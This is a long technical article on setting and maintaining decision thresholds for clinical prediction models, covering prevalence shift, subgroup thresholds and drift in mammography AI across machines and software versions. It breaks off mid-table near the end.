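The developer should write down the threshold before testing, whatever method produced it. If the threshold performs poorly on the test set, adjusting it in response turns the test set into a second validation set, so a fair test of the new threshold needs new patients.

A fixed threshold applies only to the trained model it was chosen for. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models on simulated data and found that decisions changed mostly for patients near the threshold. For flexible neural networks, changing only the random starting point altered the predictions about as much as drawing new training data did. More training data reduced this variation but did not remove it. A developer who retrains a model should therefore choose and test the threshold again, even if the data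 and code are the same.

Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every possible cut-off, not just the best ones. When researchers report only the cut-offs that did well in their own sample, reviews that combine their results overstate sensitivity at cut-offs above the standard one and understate it below. Publishing the full table takes little effort and lets a clinic with different priorities choose another threshold.

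Reporting guidelines cover some of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers explain how they chose any classification threshold. STARD 2015, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, calls for researchers to justify their cut-offs and to separate those set in advance from those explored afterwards. Its 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds items on the data used to build and test AI systems. STARD 2015 also recommends calculating the sample size beforehand, which Levis and colleagues say most studies of depression questionnaires do not do.

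These guidelines require papers to disclose how the threshold was chosen, but they do not forbid choosing it on the test patients. A paper can therefore follow them and still overstate its results. Readers then have to make the correction themselves, and for that they need the number of cases.

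## When the disease is rarer, or the patients differ, where the model is used

Even when a classifier is tested on patients who weren't used to choose the threshold, the results apply only to patients like those tested. In the clinic, the disease is usually rarer, patients who have it may be at an earlier stage, and the classifier may give some groups of patients higher scores than others.

In prevalence shift, the share of people with the disease differs between the development data and the clinic, but the features of sick people and of healthy people have the same distributions in both. Prevalence can differ between real populations, but *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that the way researchers build datasets causes the shift even more often. They recruit known patients and add some healthy people for comparison, or resample the data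 to give a rare class more weight.

### A threshold chosen on an enriched sample

Because cases of a rare disease are expensive to collect, many developers use an enriched sample, which contains a larger share of sick people than the population to be screened. Suppose a developer takes the worked example with seven distinct scores, keeps all 100 cases, and keeps only one in 33 of the 9,900 healthy people. The sample has 400 people, of whom 25% are ill. These are the average results over many such samples, next to those for the whole population:

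| Lowest score flagged | Cases found | False alarms in sample | F2 in sample | False alarms in population | F2 in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 44 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 26 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 2.6 | 0.69 | 86 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 79 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 221 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 12.5 | 0.89 | 411 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 27.5 | 0.90 | 906 | 0.34 |
| Near 0 | 100 | 300 | 0.63 | 9,900 | 0.05 |

In the sample, F2 is highest when the programme flags everyone who scores 0.01 or more, which gives a precision of about 77%. In the population, the same threshold flags 1,000 people, compared with 150 at the threshold that maximises F2 there, and gives a precision of 9.4% and an F2 of 0.34. Sensitivity (94%) and specificity (about 91%) are the same in both, so a developer who checked only those two would miss the drop in precision and F2.

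The search picks the wrong threshold because false alarms are 33 times rarer in the sample than in the population. In the sample, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 finds 5 more cases and adds 15 false alarms, which raises F2. In the population, those 5 cases come with 495 more false alarms. F1 and F0.5 have the same problem. In the sample, F1 is highest at 0.05 and F0.5 at 0.10, so the programme would flag 500 people using F1 or 300 using F0.5, instead of 70.

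*Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* reports precision on a deliberately balanced set of samples, and notes that it would be lower where 5–10% of biopsies show the disease. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) calculated how much precision would fall if malignant nodules were rarer than in their 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of which showed one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 95% if 70% of nodules were malignant, but 29% if only 5% were.

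### Correcting the odds

For calibrated scores there is a simple correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. A person's odds of disease equal the prevalence odds multiplied by how many times more common her score is among the sick than among the healthy. Under prevalence shift that multiple is the same in both places, so only the prevalence odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

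The prevalence odds are 1/3 in the enriched sample and 1/99 in the population, so the correction divides each person's odds by 33, much as dividing by 99 undid the reweighting in the earlier example. It turns a score of 0.786 from a model calibrated on the sample into the real risk of 0.10. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same rule for any number of classes: multiply each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

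The corrected scores still need a threshold that suits the clinic, but a threshold based on benefit and harm does not change. A clinic that accepts 15 false alarms per case flags everyone with a corrected score of at least 0.0625 or, equivalently, an uncorrected score of at least 0.69.

The threshold that maximises F-beta in the sample is no longer the best one where the disease is rarer. In the sample, the best F2 is 0.90, so the formula puts the threshold at 0.90 / 5 = 0.18, which means accepting 4.5 false alarms per extra case. Dividing the odds by 33 lowers the threshold to 0.0066, but the programme would still flag the same 1,000 people, which means accepting 150 false alarms per extra case. The developer has to repeat the search, counting each healthy person in the sample 33 times. On average, this reproduces the last column of the table.

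However, a search with so few healthy people is noisy. Only 2.6 of the 300 are expected to score 0.25 or more, and each one represents 33 false alarms. In about 7% of such samples, none would score that high, and the estimated precision at a threshold of 0.25 would be 100%. Enrichment reduces the number of people needed to measure sensitivity, but it leaves few high-scoring healthy people, on whom the precision estimate depends.

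The correction also matters when a model moves from one real population to another. Using corrected scores and its threshold of 0.0625, the clinic would flag the group that scored 0.10 in the original population if the new prevalence were 1%. At 0.5%, that group's risk would be 5.2%, so the clinic should not flag it. At 2%, the clinic should also flag the group that scored 0.05. Often nobody knows the new prevalence exactly. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, suggest agreeing on the lowest and highest plausible values and averaging a model's net benefit over that range.

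### Tests of the correction

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau and colleagues measured the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 medical image classification tasks, 24 of them with two classes. Cut-offs tuned on development data did not transfer to data with a different prevalence. F1 on the development data differed from F1 after the shift by up to 0.46, and still by up to 0.35 with recalibration.

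Some gap will remain even when every score is right, because F1 depends on prevalence. In the worked example, F2 is 0.90 in the enriched sample, but no threshold can raise it above 0.58 in the population. Recalibration is still worth doing because it improves decisions, and adjusting the models with an estimate of the new prevalence cut the expected cost of their errors by 25% on average. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that developers can reliably estimate the new prevalence from the new hospital's data without its diagnoses.

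One common way to do this is an algorithm called expectation maximisation:

1. Start from the old prevalence.
2. Correct every new patient's score to the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Applying these steps to the 10,000 people, with the scores from the enriched sample, lowers the estimate from 25% to 7.1%, 3.3% and 2.1%, after which it settles towards the true 1%. This works because the scores are calibrated on the enriched sample. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that with a miscalibrated model the method may not find the true prevalence, however many patients it is applied to. The correction also needs the old prevalence, which for a trained classifier is the share of cases in its training data, or the reweighted share if the developer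 reweighted the cases in training.

Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested the odds correction by running a published model on heart tracings from 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model had been trained on patients in New York to estimate the probability of each of 11 heart conditions and of having any of them. Its average score for each individual condition was between 0.28 and 0.42, although the conditions affected between 0.6% and 22.4% of the Boston patients. The model scored patients as if each condition affected about half of them.

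The researchers multiplied the odds by each condition's prevalence odds in the New York training data, and used no diagnoses from Boston. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve found in 5.1% of patients, the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.046. Across all 12 outputs, the average gap between mean score and actual frequency fell from about 0.27 to about 0.02. The correction did worst on fluid around the heart, where the corrected scores averaged 2.2% but only 0.6% of patients had the condition. Recalibrating on local diagnoses closed that gap. The patients' doctors had already ordered heart scans, so the result is weak evidence about screening healthy people. But it suggests that a hospital without labelled data can remove most of this kind of error using only each condition's published prevalence in the training data.

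When a disease is rare, precision can be low even after correction. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. On the full test set of 26,408 images, about 12% of which showed early cancer, the winning program had a precision of 32% at the threshold that found 90% of the cancers. When the organisers drew test sets with 100 normal images for each cancer, as in routine check-ups, its precision was 3.5%, and no other team did better.

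The lower share of diseased images accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. A precision of 32% at 90% recall means that the program flagged about 27% of normal images. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision drops to 3.3% when there are 100 normal images for each diseased one. The winning team had recalibrated its scores for the expected 100-to-1 ratio with a method from Godau and colleagues. The recalibration cannot explain the team's win, because it does not change how a program ranks the images, and the contest's measures depend only on that ranking.

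### When the sick look different

The odds correction assumes that diseased patients look the same in both places, which is often untrue. People whose symptoms sent them to a hospital tend to have larger tumours or more advanced disease than people found by screening. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test developed where a disease is common usually has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of bias, cites MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, which seemed far more accurate in studies of patients with symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' X-ray collections may also contain too much obvious disease.

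In the worked example, suppose half of the cases found by screening are too mild to raise the score. Recall at any useful threshold then drops by about half, and multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not restore it. Detecting this problem requires labelled patients from the new setting.

Sensitivity and specificity can change substantially between datasets, as Sadib and colleagues found when they applied their thyroid program, with its thresholds frozen, to 614 images from a second collection. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the average gap between scores and observed frequencies rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The program was designed to refer uncertain images to a radiologist, and the share it referred rose from 31% to 84%. A smaller share of the nodules in the second collection were malignant (38%), but a change in prevalence alone cannot lower the AUROC, so the images themselves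 must have differed.

Moving a model from the community to a hospital can also fail. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model that identifies chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women. Its developers set the threshold at 9.81%, the prevalence in their American data, and tested the model on women with symptoms at a Chinese hospital, where 17.08% had the disease. Sensitivity there was 36.9%, and net benefit was 0.052, lower than the 0.081 from referring every woman.

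The higher prevalence explains only part of this. There were 2.76 times as many cases as the model predicted, so its average predicted risk was about 6.2%, lower than the prevalence in the American data. Correcting the odds for the higher prevalence would raise that average only to about 11%. The model's questions must have meant something different for these patients, and the hospital would have needed to recalibrate the model on its own cases.

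The odds correction is also wrong for some changes in prevalence. Flores and colleagues distinguish diseases that cause the measurements, as a tumour causes a shadow on an X-ray, from forecasts in which the measurements come first, as age comes before a heart attack. If a town has fewer old people, heart attacks are rarer there, but a 70-year-old's risk may be the same as anywhere else. The correction also fails for the high-risk family clinic from the section on F-beta. After the clinic takes the 70 highest scorers, the prevalence among the rest falls from 1% to 0.56%. The correction would lower the estimate of the next group's risk from 25% to 16%, although the true risk is still 25%.

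Adding enriched data to the training set can also make a classifier worse. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) compared models trained on one screening collection with models also trained on outside collections rich in abnormal images. Each added collection worsened the results on the screening images, and the models trained on mixed data missed about 45–47% of suspicious cases. Their AUROC also fell, so a new threshold would have recovered only some of the loss.

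### One threshold for several groups of patients

A hospital's patients belong to different groups, and a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for each group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between groups in 133 models, using 702,206 images of chests, skin and retinas from 10 public datasets. Each model was a logistic regression on top of one of 13 existing image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that found 80% of positive validation images and applied it to everyone.

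Two of the chest X-ray datasets, from hospitals in Boston and California, record patients' race. The gap in the table is the difference between the racial groups with the highest and the lowest false positive rate, per 100 X-rays without the finding:

| | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
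| Models with a significant race gap in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives | 12 | 6 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

The comparison with chance is necessary because the highest and lowest of several groups always differ somewhat. Separating the hospitals also matters because they have different shares of each racial group, so a difference between hospitals can look like one between races. When the researchers pooled all the chest X-rays, 40 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, which disappeared within each hospital.

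A lower false positive rate often came with lower sensitivity. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model had a false positive rate of 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, but it found only 50% of positive X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% for white patients. In 60 of the 117 Boston models, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity. About 29 would be expected if the two were unrelated.

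We would expect this pattern when a model ranks every group about equally well but gives some groups higher scores overall. A single threshold then corresponds to a different point on each group's ROC curve. The cause of the score differences is less clear, and Lotfinia and colleagues write that their tests do not identify one. The encoder's pretraining is probably not the cause, since the gap was about as large with encoders trained on racially balanced data, and even with an encoder whose weights were random. Age and the direction of the X-ray beam do not fully explain the gap either. When the researchers compared patients from the same hospital and age band, imaged with the same beam direction, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap.

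Moderate differences in ranking between races could have gone unnoticed, so the finding that ranking was equal is weaker than it looks. In Boston, the median race gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of models. The pattern was similar for sex, with many gaps in false positives and hardly any in AUROC. Within hospitals, however, 64 of 117 models ranked patients significantly less accurately in some age groups than in others, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

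### Arguments for and against separate thresholds

The main argument for group-specific thresholds is that the same score can mean a different risk. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, in which the clinic flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%:

| | Score | People | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 40% |
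| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 60% |

The scores are calibrated for the group as a whole, since 80% of the people who score 0.8 are ill, as are 20% of those who score 0.2. But the clinic flags 10 men it shouldn't and misses 10 women it should flag. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that doctors who know about such a gap have a reason to treat the groups differently on their own. Setting an explicit threshold for each sex, or recalibrating the scores separately, which has the same effect, would at least let others inspect the difference in treatment.

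The objection is that small groups rarely supply enough data. In the worked example, 150 of 10,000 people score 0.10. Telling a true risk of 10% from one of 20% takes about 85 people with that score, so finding 85 in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population would mean screening more than 50,000 people. Levis and colleagues showed that the best cut-off on a depression questionnaire can easily differ between small samples by chance. Too little data was also a problem in intensive care, where a widely used risk score ranked African American patients by risk more accurately than white patients but was badly miscalibrated for them. Because about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died, Flores and colleagues did not think their data could support a general conclusion.

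Separate thresholds also take little effort to set. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine each group's threshold before they retrain a model, although they did not test whether this closes the gaps. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) argues that group thresholds are easy to audit, because a hospital can log the benefits and harms of each one, but concedes that they cannot repair biased data. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the records list some of its sick members as healthy, and a threshold tuned on those records will keep missing such patients.

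On the other side, equal error rates can require unequal treatment of people with the same risk. Take two groups of 1,000 people whose scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, and a shared threshold of 0.10:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.20 (ill) | 200 (40) | 50 (10) |
| People scoring 0.02 (ill) | 800 (16) | 950 (19) |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% |

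The gaps are large, but everyone flagged has a 20% risk and everyone else a 2% risk, whatever their group. To raise group B's sensitivity to 71%, the clinic would have to flag more than 500 group B members with a 2% risk, which would produce 49 false alarms for each case found. Group B has a lower sensitivity because fewer of its cases show clear signs. A better test might help group B, but a lower threshold would mostly send healthy people for follow-up. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), on skin cancer models, notes that such fairness criteria can be incompatible and that enforcing them can reduce accuracy.

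This defence of a shared threshold depends on the model being calibrated within each group, which a hospital has to check. Calibration within groups does not close the gaps in their error rates. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models over 48 held-out runs, recalibrating each group separately could narrow those gaps noticeably or make them worse. A hospital therefore has to choose between giving every group the same risk at the threshold and giving them equal error rates. For screening, the same risk seems the better goal, because it gives every patient the same trade-off between a missed disease and a needless test.

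A last objection to setting thresholds by race is that hospital records of race are crude. Otabor and colleagues had no known race or ethnicity for 2,742 of their 45,878 patients, and thresholds set by race don't specify which one to use for them or for people of mixed descent. But a threshold can vary with something else the hospital records anyway. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses without using race, by setting separate thresholds for the two directions in which technicians take chest X-rays.

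## Keeping a threshold right across machines, sites and years

A new X-ray machine, a software upgrade or a few years of changing practice can raise or lower the scores of everyone screened, even when the patients stay much the same. A carefully chosen threshold may then flag far too many people or far too few. Breast screening is a good place to study this because programmes screen large numbers of women on machines from several makers, and cancer registries later record which women had cancer.

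### A threshold tuned on old images

In the NHS, two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements in a step called arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Google program could replace the second reader. They first ran it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites of two London services. This live test was silent, meaning the program scored every image but did not affect anyone's care.

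The researchers chose a separate threshold for each service and left the model unchanged. Using older mammograms set aside for tuning, they picked the threshold with the highest sensitivity that was clinically and operationally acceptable for the service. On the 2015–2016 mammograms, the model flagged 6.5% of women, against 5.5% for the first reader. It found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, against 43.7% for the first reader.

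On live images the same approach produced far too many flags. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds:

| | Program, before | First reader, before | Program, after | First reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The program ranked women as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the old and the live data. So the scale of the scores had moved, and a new threshold could correct most of the problem. The 0.98 slightly overstates the program's accuracy because it counts only cancers that doctors found within three months of screening. The live test had only 73 of these. On the older images, the program's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at screening but 54.1% when the researchers included cancers found later.

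A newer machine probably explains much of the shift. In the older data, the program flagged 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, but 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. The first live rates, 11.3% and 12.3%, were close to the Selenia Dimensions rate. Kelly and colleagues also point to the eight-year gap between the tuning images and the live ones, during which human readers became more specific. Breaking down the old results by machine would have given some warning of the shift.

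### Call-back rate as a stand-in for accuracy

Kelly and colleagues used two limits to choose the new thresholds. The program's call-back rate could exceed the first reader's by at most 2 percentage points, and the predicted arbitration rate had to stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone.

They relied on call-back rates because they could not yet measure accuracy. A biopsy result takes weeks, and a missed cancer may not appear until the next screening round, three years later in the NHS. The call-back rate is available immediately and is based on many more events. In service 1's first period, the program flagged about 153 of 1,358 women and the first reader about 52, a gap much too large to be chance. The 1,358 women probably had only about 10 cancers that screening could find, too few to tell a good threshold from a poor one.

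The arbitration limit protects the program's main benefit, saving time. Kelly and colleagues count one arbitration read as five ordinary reads. When they simulated replacing the second reader with the program on the older images, ordinary reads fell by 46%, arbitration reads rose by 60%, and total reading time fell by 32%. Doubling the program's flags could cancel much of that saving.

The limits worked better at service 1, which ended exactly 2 points above its first reader, than at service 2, which ended 5.3 points above. If service 2's new threshold met the limit on the first 2,320 women, the program should have flagged about 7% of the next 3,726. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 10% it did flag. Kelly and colleagues report large week-to-week differences in the women screened, and cancer was more common in the second period. Two weeks of data were too little to set a good threshold,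 though they did show that the original one was wrong.

First readers' callback rate also depends on the mix of women screened. On the older images, first readers called back 11.8% of women attending their first screening, when there are no earlier images to compare, while the program flagged 7.1%. Among women who had attended before, the rates work out at about 4.5% for first readers and 6.4% for the program. If the share of first-time attenders rose from 14% to 30%, the gap between program and reader would shrink from 1 percentage point to about zero without any change in the program. A clinic that uses this kind of limit should therefore compare the program with first readers separately in each group.

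### One programme, three machines

A screening programme can have the same problem on a single day if its sites use different machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites. The women had 130 cancers, of which radiologists had found 115 at screening and doctors diagnosed the other 15 within a year. The program gives each examination a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers simulated using it as the only reader.

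The scores depended heavily on the machine. The median was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. For cancers found at screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, Philips images still scored about 10 points lower on average. Each site used one machine at a time, so differences between sites might explain some of the gap.

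Blum and colleagues first chose one threshold for all the machines and then one for each, using Youden's index both times:

| Machine | Cancers | Threshold | Share flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23 → 37 | 23.5% → 12.9% | 67 → 65 |
| GE | 21 | 23 → 30 | 22.7% → 17.2% | 19 → 19 |
| Philips | 35 | 23 → 16 | 5.0% → 8.4% | 23 → 27 |
| All | 130 | | 18.6% → 12.7% | 109 → 111 |

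Separate thresholds removed almost a third of the flags and found two more cancers. On Siemens machines, the higher threshold avoided about 620 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. On Philips machines, the lower threshold added only about 50 false alarms for each extra cancer detected, and sensitivity rose from 65.7% to 77.1%. With a single threshold of 23, the programme accepted many more false alarms per cancer among some women than others because of where they had their mammogram.

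The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. There were too few cancers to split the data, so the researchers tested the thresholds on the same women they had used to choose them, which tends to make results look better than they are. The GE threshold was based on 21 cancers. Youden's index also gives one cancer the same weight as about 170 false alarms at this prevalence, so a real screening programme would probably want stricter thresholds. Even at 12.7%, the program flagged twice as many examinations as the 6.3% that radiologists currently discuss at consensus conferences, where they decide whom to call back.

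The programme can set the threshold on each machine to flag the same share of healthy women, which depends much less on cancer cases. With 5,764 Philips examinations, it could estimate a specificity of 95% to within about 0.6 points, whereas the sensitivity estimate of 77.1% has an interval from 59.9% to 89.6%. This works if the machines are used on similar women and the classifier ranks them equally well on each. If it ranks them worse on one machine, sensitivity will be lower there even though specificity is equal, so the programme still has to check how many cancers are detected on each machine.

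Using different thresholds for different machines is a problem for radiologists who see the raw scores. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but far below typical on a Siemens machine, so a radiologist who mostly reads Siemens images might dismiss a suspicious Philips one. For this reason, Blum and colleagues think a single threshold may be more practical, and suggest that programmes standardise their machines. Programmes could also convert each machine's scores to calibrated risks before anyone sees them, so that a given number means the same thing on every machine. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing a similar step for the NHS.

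### Calibrating on the wrong population

The Swiss and NHS studies found existing mismatches, while Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) created them deliberately in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. Using 46,299 Swedish screening examinations, they found the threshold at which each of three commercial programs, from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel, detected as many cancers as two radiologists did. They then repeated this on unrepresentative samples, applied the resulting thresholds to the target population, and measured how much the results changed.

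| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers found | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Early healthy women, late cancers | All years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Late healthy women, early cancers | All years | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Cancers at 55 or under, healthy women over 55 | All ages | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
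| Women with dense breasts only | All women | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |

(Each range covers the three programs. "Early" means 2008–2012 and "late" means 2015–2019.)

Using one manufacturer's threshold on another's images changed the number of false alarms much more than the number of cancers found. Suppose the right threshold finds 80 cancers and raises 300 false alarms per 10,000 women. For the program with the largest change, using the GE threshold on Philips images would find about 27 more cancers and raise about 1,330 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra cancer. Using the Philips threshold on GE images would find 24 fewer cancers and raise about 235 fewer false alarms. A clinic could easily welcome the lower call-back rate without noticing the missed cancers.

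The three programs in Sweden needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE ones, while ProFound AI, in the Swiss study, needed a lower one. A hospital therefore cannot copy a machine's threshold correction from one program to another.

Leaving a small group out of the calibration sample can matter too. Excluding the very few women with the densest category of breast hardly affected the AUROC, but it changed the threshold enough to raise false positive rates by 27% to 35%. An unchanged AUROC therefore does not show that a calibration sample is good enough for setting a threshold.

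The length of follow-up also affects any threshold that aims to match human readers. When Schurz and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93%, but with 36 months of follow-up it was 54%. Many of the cancers counted in a short follow-up are ones the radiologists had found, so the comparison favours them. At 12 months, none of the programs could match the radiologists without a large rise in false alarms, whereas at 36 months the programs did about as well as the radiologists. A hospital that tunes a program to match its readers using one year of follow-up will set the threshold too low.

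### Upgrades to the machine and to the program

A software upgrade to a mammography machine can also make a threshold wrong. Researchers ran an AI program on a Scottish service's mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The maker's preset threshold would have called back 48% of the women. A threshold tuned to the site did much better until four of the five machines, all of them Selenia Dimensions, received a software upgrade at different times. The program's call-backs on each machine roughly tripled after its upgrade, although the program had not changed. Human readers' call-back rates hardly moved, so the new images looked normal to them. The program needed a threshold of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for those taken after it. With both in place, it would have called back 13% of women, still more than twice the first reader's rate.

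The AI program can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of the commercial program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, the newer version gave a high risk score to 689 and the older one to 642. Before carrying a threshold over, a hospital also has to check how many healthy women get a high score from each version, because the newer one may flag more of them too.

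### Setting a local threshold

A hospital can turn these lessons into a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Check the ranking on labelled images.** Collect past examinations with known outcomes and measure how well the program separates cancers from healthy women on each machine. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, describe a shared Swedish platform for doing this before a hospital buys anything. The programs run in a private cloud, so vendors never see the images and hospitals never see the vendors' code.
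2. **Run the program silently on current images.** Cover every machine and compare its flags with the readers' decisions. Nobody acts on the flags yet.
3. **Set the threshold.** Start from the number of false alarms that the programme accepts per extra cancer, or from its call-back capacity. Use the current images to find the score that gives the intended flag rate on each machine.
4. **Test the threshold on later weeks.** Freeze it and check that the flag rate stays where the programme expects it. At service 2 in the NHS study, this step would have exposed the second threshold as too low.
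5. **Write down the conditions.** Record the program version, each machine's model and software version, the expected flag rate and the dates of the images.

The first two steps need different images. A hospital can be confident that a woman was healthy only after up to three years of follow-up, so fully labelled images are always old, and the machines may have changed since. Schurz and colleagues had images up to 2021 but, because of the follow-up period, could use only those up to April 2019. Recent images lack these labels but show what scores the program gives on the current machines. The hospital can therefore test the ranking on the older images and set the threshold on the recent ones. If a machine is too new to have any labelled images, the hospital has to accept more uncertainty about missed cancers on that machine.

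An enriched sample greatly reduces the computing needed for the first step. For examinations in 2017, Schurz and colleagues compared the full set of about 40,900 with a sample of 5,201 that kept all 867 cancers and five healthy examinations per cancer. After they reweighted the healthy examinations, the two sets gave very similar results.

The silent run should last longer than the few weeks project plans tend to allow. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, ran a program silently for eight months in South Birmingham, during which the human readers called back 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. Kelly and colleagues had 73 cancers after eight weeks at two services. With so few cancers, a silent run can reveal a serious fault but not a moderate loss of sensitivity.

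### Why drift is hard to see

Once the program is in use, the clinic knows the flag rate the same day and precision after the follow-up tests, and it learns about missed cancers over the following years.

Suppose a clinic screens 500 women a week, 0.8% of whom have cancer. The program flags 5% of the women, finds 90% of the cancers and has a precision of about 15%. This is roughly how much data the clinic needs for an 80% chance of detecting each change, using the usual 5% significance level:

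| Change | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate doubles to 10% | About 180 examinations | Under a week |
| Flag rate rises to 6% | About 3,900 examinations | 8 weeks |
| Precision halves to 7.5% | About 150 flagged women | 6 weeks, plus time for tests |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | About 85 cancers | 5 months, plus up to 3 years for missed cancers to appear |

A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means one extra missed cancer every two or three weeks. Checking each of the clinic's five machines separately takes five times as long. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in any one group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. At the detection rate in their live test, finding that many would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

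Weekly figures also vary by chance. With 500 women and an expected flag rate of 5%, chance alone can produce anywhere from about 10 to 40 flags in a week, and changes in who attends widen that range. A clinic that adjusts the threshold after every unusual week will mostly be reacting to noise. Kelly and colleagues leave open how often to update a threshold.

The flag rate can also look acceptable while the program is missing cancers. At the general threshold of 23, the program flagged only 5.0% of the women screened on the Philips machines, fewer than the 8.2% whom radiologists there had sent to a consensus conference. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers the radiologists had found, but an upper limit on the flag rate, such as the NHS study's, would not have detected the problem. A monitoring rule therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and should track the flag rate separately for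 each machine.

Letting software adjust the threshold automatically to hold the flag rate constant is risky. If the classifier starts to rank women badly, the flag rate will stay on target while more of the flags go to women without cancer. If cancer becomes more common, the software will raise the threshold when the screening programme should be calling back more women.

### What should trigger a change

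A clinic has reason to check its threshold, even if no monitored figure has changed yet, when it installs a new machine, upgrades the software on an existing one, or adopts a new version of the AI program, or when the screening programme changes the ages it invites. The clinic should ask suppliers to announce upgrades in advance, then run the program on the affected machine without acting on its scores until it has compared them with the old ones. With a new program version, it can run both versions on the same recent images, so that differences between the women screened don't affect the comparison.

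Other triggers come from monitoring. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, a proposal for managing AI in radiology, recommend tracking the distribution of a program's outputs, since a sudden shift could mean a problem, and sending alerts to the manufacturer. They also suggest that hospitals do this on one shared platform, because building a separate system for every program would cost too much. The pattern of the change helps to identify the cause:

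| What the clinic sees | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate jumps on one machine | New software or settings on that machine | Return to human reading there, then reset its threshold |
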